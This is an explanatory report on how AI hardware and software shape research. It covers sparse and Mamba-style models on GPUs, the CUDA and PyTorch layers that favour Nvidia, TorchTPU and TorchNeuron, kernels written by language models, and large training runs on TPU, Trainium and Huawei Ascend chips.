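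The comparison also changed the algorithm and the chip at the same time. It shows that a sparse method on a CPU can beat a dense method on a GPU for this task, but a chip built for the sparse method might have beaten both. ThirdAI, a company that grew out of the project, later trained a recommendation model with 1.6 billion weights on CPUs. Most of the weights in such a model sit in lookup tables and need very little arithmetic, so the weight count is a poor measure of the computation required. SLIDE never spread widely, and the largest recommendation systems kept using GPUs.

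### Mixture-of-experts layers

Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's V3 are sparser than any of the pruned language models above, but they run well on GPUs because the chip skips whole matrices instead of single weights, and every matrix it does use is dense. When each token uses eight of a layer's 256 experts, about 97% of the expert weights are unused for that token. An expert is in effect a very large block, and Xia's larger blocks ran faster than the smaller ones for a similar reason.

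The mixture-of-experts layer still needs a big batch. Each expert receives on average one token in 32, so the whole batch needs about 9,400 tokens to give every expert the roughly 295 that keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. The design falls between an ordinary layer, where all tokens share one matrix, and the earlier exercise, where every input had its own matrix. Large AI companies can fill these batches because they train on huge amounts of text and serve many users at once. Someone running the model alone can't fill them, but still gains from loading only a small part of the model for each token.

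Mixture-of-experts models were a way to get sparsity on hardware built for dense matrix multiplication. That hardware favored large experts, although many small experts or single weights would give a model finer control over what it skips.

### How Mamba became a matrix product

The most successful rewriting so far is of the recurrent network. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in 2023 as an alternative to the transformer whose work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. For each number x in a token's list, it keeps a short list h, the state, and updates it like this:

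hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

yₜ = cₜ · hₜ

Here y is the output. The model computes a, b and c from the current token, so how much of the old state it keeps and what it adds can depend on that token. An LSTM puts its state through a function such as tanh at every step, so the chip must take the steps in order. Mamba doesn't apply such a function to its state, so a program can merge neighbouring steps. Two steps that multiply the state by a₁ and a₂ become one step that multiplies it by a₂a₁. By merging pairs, then pairs of pairs, the chip can process a long text in a small number of rounds. Mamba's kernel also keeps the states on the chip, much as FlashAttention does with its scores.

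None of this is a matrix product, however, so it runs on the ordinary cores, which are far slower than the Tensor Cores.

Dao and Gu fixed this in Mamba-2 (2024) by simplifying a. In Mamba, every number in the state has its own a, while in Mamba-2 they all share one. The third output then becomes

y₃ = (c₃ · b₃) x₃ + a₃ (c₃ · b₂) x₂ + a₃a₂ (c₃ · b₁) x₁

Multiplying a c by a b gives a score for a pair of tokens, as multiplying a query by a key does in attention, and the a's reduce the scores of older tokens. The chip can compute all the scores together as one matrix product, but only because the shared a is a single number that can be factored out.

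A table of scores for the whole text would grow quadratically with the text's length, as in attention. Mamba-2 therefore cuts the text into chunks, uses the table within each chunk and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. This can take more FLOPs than merging steps, but most of those FLOPs run on the Tensor Cores. Dao and Gu reported that Mamba-2's layer was two to eight times as fast as Mamba's, which let them use a much larger state. Stanić's team had simplified its quasi-LSTM for the same reason.

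### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Recurrent layers of this kind are now in large commercial models, usually together with some attention. Only about 8% of the layers in Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025) use attention, and most of the others are Mamba-2 or ordinary feed-forward layers. Nvidia kept this combination in the larger Nemotron 3 models and added mixture-of-experts layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, use three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and Alibaba used the same approach in Qwen3.5 in 2026. Linear attention, like Mamba-2, replaces the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size state.

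The designers keep some full attention because a fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long document. This limits accuracy, not speed, and better chips would not remove the limit.

MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its MiniMax-01 model, but returned to full attention in every layer of M2, released in October 2025. The company said that hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests but did worse at multi-step reasoning in larger models. It also said that the software for linear attention was less mature. The software problem is a lottery effect rather than a weakness of the method itself, and MiniMax's account doesn't show which of the two reasons would have been enough on its own.

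### Sorting the cases

| Idea | What happened | Main reason, as far as the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured sparsity in smaller networks | Accurate, but gained little speed | Hardware |
| Pruning finished language models | Less accurate than a smaller dense model | Accuracy |
| Capsule networks | Slow, and never worked at scale | Can't tell |
| SLIDE | Fast on one very sparse kind of task | Can't tell for other tasks |
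| Mixture-of-experts | Widely used | Sparsity in a form that suits the GPU |
| Mamba and linear attention | Widely used in hybrids | Rescued by rewriting |

It is hard to tell how much hardware held back capsule networks, because they ran slowly and also didn't work well on large images. A comparison at equal FLOPs would help, as it did for the LSTM, but it would need a capsule design that works on large images, and nobody has one. Engineering effort also differed. Dao, who had already written FlashAttention, designed Mamba's kernels, while capsule researchers mostly relied on the operations their frameworks provided. It may be possible to reformulate capsules for this hardware as successfully as Mamba-2 did for Mamba, or their many small matrix multiplications may rule that out.

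The list is also biased because it contains only published ideas. If a researcher tries something unusual, finds that it runs 20 times slower than a transformer and gives up after a week, there is no record of the attempt. If the hardware lottery is as strong as Hooker fears, most of the ideas it holds back would have been abandoned before publication.

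## How do CUDA, compilers and frameworks tie AI work to Nvidia's chips?

Most AI researchers rarely write CUDA code. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which offers ready-made operations like matrix multiplication, and other software turns these into instructions for a chip. Amazon says 85% of AI researchers and developers use PyTorch, according to ITPro's *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool*. A PyTorch program may mention Nvidia's software only once, in the word "cuda" that tells PyTorch where to put a model. Most of the dependence on Nvidia is in the lower layers of software, which programmers have tuned for its GPUs since 2007.

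### From a PyTorch operator to the chip

To compute a neural network layer on an H100, a program asks PyTorch to multiply two matrices. PyTorch checks which device holds them and calls the version of the multiplication operator written for that device. A rival chip company therefore has to supply its own version of every operator that people use, including those for backpropagation. TorchTPU, Google's new software for running PyTorch on TPUs, supports about 450 operators (*Introducing TorchTPU*, TorchTPU Team, 2026).

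In eager mode, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. It calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, for the multiplication, and cuBLAS picks a prewritten kernel to suit the size of the matrices. ReLU then runs as a separate kernel. In compiled mode, PyTorch records the operations as a graph. A compiler called Inductor then merges some of them and generates new kernels.

Merging operations into one kernel saves memory traffic. At peak speed the multiplication takes about 4.3 microseconds. ReLU needs very little arithmetic, but reading its 2.1 million inputs from main memory and writing its outputs back moves 8.4 MB, which takes another 2.5 microseconds. A merged kernel avoids this traffic by applying ReLU before the results leave the chip. To compete, a rival needs both a library of fast kernels and a compiler that can merge operations.

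CUDA provides a language for writing kernels, the programs that run on the GPU. It also provides a runtime, which reserves GPU memory and starts each kernel. A rival must replace both, and its customers must rewrite or translate any CUDA kernels they have written. PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, mostly generates kernels in Triton, a different language that came from OpenAI.

Nvidia's software turns CUDA kernels into PTX, an intermediate set of instructions, and then into machine code for a specific generation of GPU. Triton produces PTX directly but still needs Nvidia's software to turn it into machine code. A rival chipmaker has to write a compiler that produces machine code for its own chips, which takes detailed knowledge of how those chips move data.

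The many chips that run a large model must also exchange results. During training, for example, GPUs working on different batches add up their corrections to the weights. PyTorch passes this job to NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, which sends the data over NVLink and InfiniBand connections. A rival has to provide fast links and software that uses them well.

Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU* describes Google's replacements for these layers. AMD's are closer to Nvidia's, because AMD also makes GPUs.

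| Layer | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU with TorchTPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | rocBLAS, MIOpen | Tokamax and other Pallas kernels |
| Compiler for recorded graphs | Inductor | Inductor | XLA |
| Languages for custom kernels | CUDA, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas |
| Communication | NCCL | RCCL | tpu_dist |

### How portable frameworks were in 2023

*The Grand Illusion* (2023), by Mince, Dinh and colleagues including Sara Hooker, tested how well PyTorch and two Google frameworks, TensorFlow and JAX, ran on different chips. The team selected each framework's 20 most-used functions and five random ones from each tenth of its usage ranking. Exclusions left 63 functions for PyTorch, 65 for TensorFlow and 63 for JAX. They tested each function on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU v3-8, mostly using tests adapted from the framework's own.

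| Framework | Failed wholly or partly on the GPU | Failed wholly or partly on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 1.12 | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow 2.11 | 22% | 29% |
| JAX 0.4.8 | 2% | 3% |

The TPU itself probably caused few of PyTorch's failures, since it ran nearly all the JAX functions. Google built JAX around XLA, its compiler for TPUs, while PyTorch's support for XLA was a separate add-on. Even among the most-used PyTorch functions, 46% failed on the TPU.

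The team could time 43 PyTorch functions on both chips. All of them were slower on the TPU, and 81.4% were more than ten times slower. The largest slowdown was in argsort, which finds the order that would sort a list. It took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU. With JAX, however, 91.8% of the timed functions were faster on the TPU.

These slowdowns are weak evidence of how long it would take to train a model. XLA has to compile a program before running it, and may have to compile it again when the inputs change shape. A short test includes all of that compile time, while a training run spreads it over many steps. If argsort's 948 milliseconds were all one-off overhead, they would add less than 0.01 milliseconds per step over 100,000 steps. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that real training takes much longer than their tests. They suggest that recompilation and slow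 data transfer caused the slowdowns, but they didn't measure how much each contributed.

The averages also count every function equally. Convolution, which accounts for most of the computation in many image networks, took only 1.46 times as long on the TPU. About a fifth of PyTorch's failures there came from the lower precision of the BF16 format, which is precise enough for many networks. But a single missing operator can stop a whole model from running, and single-function tests don't measure how well a compiler merges operations or how fast chips communicate. Newer tests mostly use whole models, which avoids these problems but provides less information about functions that popular models don't need.

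### XLA, Triton, ROCm and CANN

Google's first way of running PyTorch on TPUs was PyTorch/XLA, released in 2020. It recorded a program's operations without running them, then compiled them together. According to the TorchTPU Team, developers had to mark which parts of their code to compile, compilation was slow, and there was no eager mode for running one operation at a time. PyTorch/XLA also lagged behind PyTorch's new methods for training on many chips. Google later tried translating PyTorch programs into JAX, but the extra layer caused new problems.

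Triton makes it easier to move code between Nvidia and AMD GPUs. A programmer describes what happens to each tile of a matrix, and the compiler divides the work among threads. The same kernel can run on both companies' chips, though it may need different tile sizes to run fast on each. Triton doesn't help much with TPUs, because TorchTPU compiles programs with XLA. Helion, a newer language from the PyTorch project, is meant to cover both GPUs and TPUs by generating Triton for the former and Pallas for the latter.

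AMD's alternative to CUDA is ROCm. Its kernel language, HIP, is so similar to CUDA that tools can translate much existing CUDA code automatically. PyTorch users can already switch to AMD GPUs by changing a setting, according to UA.News' *AWS unveils TorchNeuron for porting AI applications to Trainium*. Translation works less well for kernels built around one generation of Nvidia's chips. For example, FlashAttention-4 relies on an exact balance between the speeds of different circuits on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which a translation to HIP could not preserve even if it kept the arithmetic.

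Huawei's CANN has its own kernel language, libraries and communication software for the company's Ascend accelerators, and PyTorch connects to it through an adapter. For a Western company, the decision to change platforms usually depends on cost. ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026) points out that Chinese companies have little choice, so they either make their chips compatible with CUDA or give up Nvidia's software entirely. US export rules can therefore lead companies to pay for a switch they would otherwise have put off.

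### TorchTPU and TorchNeuron

In October 2026, Google and Amazon both released open-source software that makes PyTorch treat their chips as standard devices. Google had begun work on its version, TorchTPU, in mid-2025 with Meta, where PyTorch originated. The Stack's *Switching off NVIDIA AI infra could be a lot easier* quotes Lee Howes, a Google engineering lead, as saying of Google's TPU chips that "getting access through PyTorch has always been difficult". Amazon's version, TorchNeuron, launched as a public beta and runs on its Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips.

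Both use an official extension point that PyTorch provides for outside hardware. Once a chip's software registers there, PyTorch can send operators to that chip much as it sends them to Nvidia's. A developer can often change "cuda" to "tpu" or "neuron" and leave the rest of the program as it is. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Bshara, Hundt and colleagues, 2026) shows a training loop in which this is the only change, though compiled mode needs one more setting. Amazon is also helping to remove chip-specific code from PyTorch.

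Google's team reports that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, run on TorchTPU without changes. That is far better than the 2023 results would suggest, but the two tests are not directly comparable. Many of the Hugging Face models belong to a few families, such as Qwen and Llama, so they need many of the same operators. Mince's team sampled rare functions because unusual research might need them, and the Hugging Face test doesn't show how well those functions now work.

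Still, companies already use the software for real work. Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026) reports that Meta uses TorchTPU to run language models, advertising and recommendations on TPUs. Amazon says that when its engineers ran one training script on Trainium and on a conventional chip, the model learned the same things at the same rate. This is evidence that the calculations are correct, but it doesn't measure their speed.

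The main technical difficulty is still inputs of varying shape. PyTorchKR's *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, explains that TorchNeuron's compiled mode must recompile for every new shape. Amazon and Hugging Face therefore recommend padding inputs to fixed lengths. Padding a 600-token text to 1,024 tokens leaves about 41% of the processed positions empty. PyTorch reports that on TPUs, a special attention kernel for texts of different lengths processed prompts and generated text up to five times as fast as a padded version. TorchTPU reduces recompilation by letting programmers set limits within which a shape can vary.

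### Code that runs and code that runs fast

A one-word change may not be enough for top speed on TPUs. Google's TorchTPU team notes that a model's shapes and operators may favour GPUs. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of attention layers that use 64 numbers for each query and key, while current TPUs work best with 128 or 256.

The matrix unit in recent versions of Google's TPU is a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers, and the compiler fills any unused rows or columns with zeros. Attention can therefore use at most a quarter of the grid when query vectors have length 64, and at most half when they have length 128, as in Llama 3 8B. GPUs work on smaller tiles and lose little speed with either length, so anyone who designs a model for both kinds of chip has a reason to choose longer query vectors. Moving from Nvidia to Google weakens vendor lock-in, but in this respect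 it ties models even more closely to large dense matrices.

Even when a model's shapes suit the chip, tuning can make a large difference. Sail Research nearly doubled the speed at which a TPU v6e processed prompts with Google's Gemma 4 31B, from about 32% of the chip's peak to 63%. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a gain from changing one setting. An attention kernel for a small Qwen model ran correctly but loaded and processed data in blocks of about 16,000 tokens, which left little on-chip memory for fetching the next block. When engineers reduced the processing blocks to 4,000 tokens and kept the loading blocks the same size, the model generated 96,300 tokens per second on the same chip, up from 64,900.

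Ibarra and colleagues also compared Google's Ironwood TPU with Nvidia's B200 and B300, using an early version of TorchTPU. They measured the cost of serving Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, in an 8-bit format. Here is what they found when each user received 100 tokens per second:

| Chip | Cost per million tokens | TPU's saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood TPU | $0.181 | |
| Nvidia B200 | $0.222 | about 19% |
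| Nvidia B300 | $0.276 | about 34% |

The TPU's advantage came more from its lower estimated hourly cost than from speed, as it processed fewer tokens than Nvidia's chips at most settings. Nvidia still led in 4-bit formats, which Ironwood's arithmetic units don't support, though 4-bit models lose some quality. Nvidia's larger GB300 system also had an advantage of about 30% at medium response times when it used separate chips to process prompts and generate answers. Google's external software didn't yet have a fully optimised version of that technique.

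The comparison isn't fully independent either, because SemiAnalysis, which published it, was helping Google improve the software. The costs come from SemiAnalysis's own cost model. The comparison also covers only one language model, which engineers had spent hundreds of hours on, and an unfamiliar model might do much worse. For training, Google reports that an 8-billion-weight Qwen model reached up to 52% of the TPUs' peak performance, but this doesn't show what the same run would cost on Nvidia's chips.

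These figures help explain why companies with large serving bills will switch sooner than others. Suppose that moving a model from B200s to TPUs costs $500,000 in engineering time and saves 19% of the serving bill. A company that spends $10 million a year on serving would save $1.9 million a year and recover its costs in a little over three months. A company that spends $200,000 a year would need about 13 years. TorchTPU can reduce the engineering cost by making the first run easier, but not by much if most of that cost is in tuning.

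Companies can also limit the work by tuning only the parts of a model that most affect its speed. Cartesia, which makes voice AI, runs small operations on Trainium through standard PyTorch and writes custom kernels only for the layers that run repeatedly and account for most of the delay.

### Kernels written by language models

Much of the remaining work in switching to other chips is writing and tuning kernels. Specialists do this work, but language models are starting to do some of it. The task suits them because another program can test whether a kernel gives the right answer and measure how long it takes, and the model can use the results to revise the kernel.

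KernelBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2025, tests how well language models write GPU kernels for 250 PyTorch tasks. It checks each kernel's output against PyTorch's on random inputs, then compares the kernel's speed with PyTorch's. A kernel succeeds only if it is correct and faster than PyTorch by a chosen factor. At release, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

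Newer systems add a search around the model. Meta's KernelEvolve writes many versions of a kernel, tests them and builds on the best. Meta has reported that it produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks, though this isn't directly comparable with the earlier 20%, which also required speed. Business News This Week relays Meta's report that, on the company's own systems, KernelEvolve raised the throughput of an advertising workload on Nvidia GPUs by more than 60% within hours, and training throughput on MTIA, Meta's own chip, by more than 25%. The outlet doesn't describe the kernels that KernelEvolve replaced, so the gains could partly reflect how slow those kernels were.

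Such claims depend heavily on the baseline. For the layer followed by ReLU, merging the two operations reduces the ideal time from 6.8 to 4.3 microseconds. A model could therefore achieve a speedup of nearly 1.6 over eager PyTorch without improving the matrix multiplication, and Inductor might find the same merger automatically. A fair test would also compare against compiled PyTorch and the best kernels specialists have written.

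Correctness is hard to check. A kernel can pass a test on random inputs of one shape and fail on another shape or on very large values. Small rounding errors that do no visible harm in one operation might still disrupt a long training run. Google's coding agents for TPUs, which are still in preview, compare a ported model layer by layer with a reference version on a CPU. That catches more errors than checking only the final output, though a long training run would be a stronger test.

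Business News This Week argues that such tools could turn CUDA into a kind of specification. A lab would give a model its CUDA kernel, and the model would write a fast equivalent for a TPU or Trainium. This would remove much of the work of switching chips, but the outlet concedes there is no public evidence that it is happening yet. Language models may also write better code for Nvidia's platform than for its rivals'. Google says it built its agents partly because general coding assistants often lack current information about TPUs and suggest invalid settings.

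Better kernel-writing tools would also help Nvidia. KernelEvolve's larger reported gain was on Nvidia's GPUs, though the two workloads differed. If a tool makes every chip 30% faster, Nvidia's lead stays the same. The tool weakens Nvidia's position only if it helps less well-tuned chips more or makes switching between chips much easier. Easier switching seems more likely to matter, since a rival with cheaper chips doesn't need to beat Nvidia's on speed.

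### Which chips get new features first?

New models still tend to run well on Nvidia's chips first. Ibarra and colleagues report that vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models, focus on supporting Nvidia's chips on the day a model comes out. They call AMD's coverage "passable", and as of September 2026, launch-day support did not include TPUs. Getting a new model to work on TPUs takes weeks more if its tensor shapes suit the chip, and also requires new kernels if they don't.

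Google can close some of these gaps quickly. In September, its external software lacked an optimised form of speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Google was also still adding the option to process prompts and generate answers on separate chips. Google Cloud now lists both features as supported, though the listing doesn't show how fast they run.

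Google chose to support those features because many customers want them. The inventor of an unusual idea usually has to write its first kernel, and most researchers will write it for the Nvidia GPUs they already use.

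## Can frontier models be trained on chips other than Nvidia's?

Some of the strongest AI models were trained on chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and several Chinese companies report complete, large training runs on Chinese chips. The best documented of those Chinese runs used less than a third of the computation Meta used to train one model on Nvidia chips in 2024. There is less public evidence for Amazon's and AMD's chips. Announcements are hard to compare because "trained on" can refer to very different amounts of work.

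### Pre-training, post-training and serving

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. This takes thousands of chips working together, often for weeks or months. Post-training then adjusts the model with far fewer examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Serving, or inference, is running the finished model for users. It is easier to move to a new chip because small groups of chips can each handle different users, and one group's failure doesn't stop the others.

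A common estimate of the computation for pre-training is

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens

since each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and backpropagation takes about twice as much again. Dividing this by what the chips could have done at their peak rate in the same time gives the utilization:

utilization = training FLOPs / (number of chips × peak rate × time)

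A convincing success would be a complete pre-training run of a model close to the best of its time, with the number of chips and their utilization known. Much of the news about Chinese chips concerns smaller achievements. For example, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training DeepSeek's V4-Flash model on 128 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The run finished all 800 steps without errors, but each step covered at most 128 texts of 8,192 tokens, so the whole run covered at most about 840 million tokens. DeepSeek had pre-trained the model on 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many.

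### TPUs and Trainium

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of simple units that each hold one weight. Inputs enter from the left and move one unit right each clock cycle, while running sums move down. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the product to the sum from above. If a column holds the weights 3 and 5 and the inputs are 2 and 4, the sum is 6 after the first unit and 26 after the second. When full, a 256 × 256 grid does 65,536 multiplications per cycle but reads only 256 new inputs, because each input is used 256 times. It therefore needs much less memory traffic than separate multiplications would.

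The grid depends on a steady supply of data in the right order. The XLA compiler arranges this before the program runs by cutting matrices into pieces that fit the grid and planning when to move them. It can also change the number format of some operations to make them faster.

Gemini is the clearest success on chips other than Nvidia's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical paper, treats Gemini 3.1 Pro as the leading proprietary model in tests of knowledge. Google doesn't publish the size of its largest Gemini models or the number of tokens it trains them on, so outsiders can't work out how much of the chips' computing capacity training uses. Google designs the chips, the compiler and the models, so its success doesn't show how hard it would be for a customer to switch from Nvidia's chips.

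Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a better test of that. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. It is also the main user of Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres built around Trainium chips. Amazon said the same month that Rainier had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in operation and that Anthropic was using them to build and run Claude. Trainium chips, like TPUs, multiply matrices in a systolic array.

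Anthropic had to do some work on Trainium that is usually already done for Nvidia's customers. When it expanded its partnership with Amazon in 2024, it said that its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Trainium, contributing to Amazon's Neuron software for the chip, and helping to develop later generations of the chip. Few customers could do the same. The announcements show that Anthropic uses Trainium on a very large scale for both training and serving, but not that any one Claude model was pre-trained entirely on it.

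### What a move requires

A lab that wants to move pre-training to a new chip has to solve several problems, roughly in this order:

1. Kernels. The lab needs a fast kernel for every operation in the model. DeepSeek's V4 would have needed hundreds of small PyTorch operations, so the company replaced most of them with merged kernels written in TileLang, a language that supports several makes of chip.
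2. Number formats. The chip has to support the formats the model uses and add up products precisely enough. A lab that trained in FP8 and moves to a chip without it has to use a 16-bit format, which doubles the data the chip must move for those numbers.
3. Parallel layout. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the lab has to decide which chips hold which weights. The best division depends on the memory of each chip and the speed of the links between them.
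4. Communication. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro's experts need 1 GB/s of bandwidth between chips for every 6.1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic. A chip that does 1,000 TFLOP/s would need about 163 GB/s, and with less it would spend part of its time waiting for data.
5. Fault recovery. Suppose a chip fails once every five years on average. In a cluster of 8,192 chips, one would fail about every five hours, and in a cluster of 50,000, every 53 minutes. The program has to save its progress often and restart quickly without the failed chip.
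6. Checks that the model learns the same way. Engineers compare single operations with a trusted version, then train on both kinds of chip and compare the curves that show how the error falls.

Even correct programs give slightly different results on different chips, because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of addition. A small gap between two training curves may therefore be harmless or come from a faulty kernel. DeepSeek wrote kernels that always add in the same order, so its engineers can repeat a run exactly and trace a sudden rise in error to its cause. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes how China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, checks each operation and then the whole model across hardware platforms.

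### Pangu Ultra on 8,192 Ascend chips

In April 2025, Huawei published the most detailed account of a large training run on Chinese chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion weights that the company trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips.

The weights take up 270 GB at two bytes each, but each chip has 64 GB of memory. The team therefore split every large matrix across the eight chips of a server and divided the layers among eight servers, which formed a pipeline. These 64 chips held one copy of the model, and the cluster ran 128 copies on different texts.

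A pipeline leaves chips idle at the start and end of each step, because later layers have to wait for earlier ones. With p stages and n small batches,

idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

Huawei processed 2,048 texts per step for most of the run, or 16 for each copy of the model. With eight stages, the chips would have been idle 7/23 of the time, about 30%. The team instead gave each chip six thin slices of the network from different depths, so the first results reached the last chip sooner. This reduced the idle share to 7/103, or 6.8%, the same as if each copy had processed six times as many texts per step.

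Utilization was then about 43%. Huawei raised it to 52%, partly by using an Ascend counterpart to FlashAttention and kernels that multiply matrices while exchanging data with other chips. The paper calls this a 9% relative improvement, but the gain is nine percentage points, which means the cluster did about 21% more useful work per hour.

Huawei also changed the model to prevent sudden jumps in error during training. It added extra normalization steps, whose starting strength depends on the number of layers, and began training with smaller random weights. No such jumps occurred during the run. But Huawei presents these changes as remedies for a problem of very deep networks, not of Ascend chips, and they would probably be useful on GPUs too.

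In Huawei's tests, Pangu Ultra beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of the harder benchmarks with about 29% of the training FLOPs. But its scores were uneven. It got 97% on a reading test where DeepSeek's V3 got 67%, and 61% on another where V3 got 89%. The question-and-answer material in its training data could explain this, so the run is better evidence about the chips than about the model's quality. Huawei's follow-up, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025), describes training a mixture-of-experts model on Ascend chips.

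### DeepSeek's attempts to use Ascend

DeepSeek, a Huawei customer, reportedly failed to repeat Huawei's success in training models on its Ascend chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend and kept running into technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek reportedly never completed a successful training run and went back to Nvidia's chips for training, while still using Ascend for inference. DeepSeek's model was harder to train on Ascend than Huawei's Pangu Ultra because its mixture-of-experts design adds a lot of traffic between chips, and because DeepSeek had built its software around Nvidia's hardware.

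Accounts conflict over which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which it released in preview form in April 2026. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train the model. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which relays a Reuters report, gives a narrower claim from Huawei that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's chips. An unnamed US official told Reuters that it had, but Reuters couldn't find out how the official knew.

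The narrower account is safer because it has a clear source, and Huawei had good reason to claim more if it could. "Part of the training" could also mean post-training. DeepSeek's paper describes a method for dividing experts among chips. The company tested it on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and it made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. But the kernel DeepSeek released with the paper was written in CUDA.

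Other groups have since post-trained V4 on Ascend. According to the Shenzhen government, a team that included Huawei post-trained the full V4-Pro on at least 1,000 chips (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were still struggling with training.

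DeepSeek is now doing much of the work needed for a full move to Huawei's Ascend chips. On 30 September it released libraries for matrix multiplication and communication on the Ascend 950, and added native support for the chip to TileLang, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei engineers work in DeepSeek's offices and use its suggestions in designing chips. Exame also points out that DeepSeek tested the communication library on an experimental, hand-tuned setup, and that tests of single components don't show how fast a full model would train.

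By December, DeepSeek was serving V4.1-Flash to users on Ascend 950 chips, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* in the Chinese state-run paper Global Times. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes a plan to train DeepSeek's next model mainly on the same chip. If DeepSeek completes that run, it will be stronger evidence than Pangu Ultra, because the lab is outside Huawei and has already failed once.

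### LongCat-2.0 and Xing 4

Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, may already have trained a frontier model on chips other than Nvidia's. On 30 June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model's description on Hugging Face, reports that the whole training run used "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of specialised AI chips, and that Meituan never had to return the model to an earlier state. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) called it the largest model so far to be fully trained on Chinese-made chips.

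The estimate of six FLOPs per weight and token allows a rough comparison of these runs:

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOPs | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | over 15 trillion | about 37 × 10²⁴ | Nvidia H100 |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 10.7 × 10²⁴ | 8,192 Ascend |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | partly Ascend, according to Huawei |
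| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | uncertain |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 48 billion | over 35 trillion | about 10 × 10²⁴ | Chinese, model not named |

LongCat-2.0 has nearly twelve times as many weights as Pangu Ultra but took about the same amount of computation to train, because it uses only 3% of its weights for each token. Training it was therefore a bigger test of the chips' memory and communication, but not of their arithmetic.

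LongCat-2.0 was also close to the leading models of its time, at least in programming. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* lists its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, as 59.5, above Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 but below Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

The type and number of chips are less certain. The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* quotes the company as claiming it used a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. But *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, in the newsletter xyzlabs, says Meituan's official material doesn't identify the chip or give the total, and that outsiders identified the Ascend 910C from clues such as its memory size. Nobody can calculate the utilization without the chip's peak rate.

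Meituan says pre-training took "millions of accelerator-hours". Ten million accelerator-hours would take 50,000 chips about eight days. Unless the true figure was in the tens of millions, either the full cluster worked on the model for a short time or Meituan used fewer chips for most of the run. In both cases, the run would be a less demanding test of fault recovery than a long run on all 50,000 chips.

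*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that China Telecom pre-trained a model with 285 billion weights on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, and that training of a trillion-weight model is under way. The company's earlier TeleChat3 models, which Huawei helped to develop, had already reached a trillion weights on Ascend chips. These runs show that a company other than Huawei can train large models on Ascend, though with Huawei's help.

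### AMD

AMD's GPUs should be the easiest alternative to Nvidia's. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a complete pre-training run by the start-up Zyphra on AMD's MI300X and an AMD network. The team adapted Megatron-LM, Nvidia's program for training large models, wrote its own kernels for some steps, and chose the shapes of the model's layers to suit the chip. But the model had only about eight billion weights, far too few for a frontier model.

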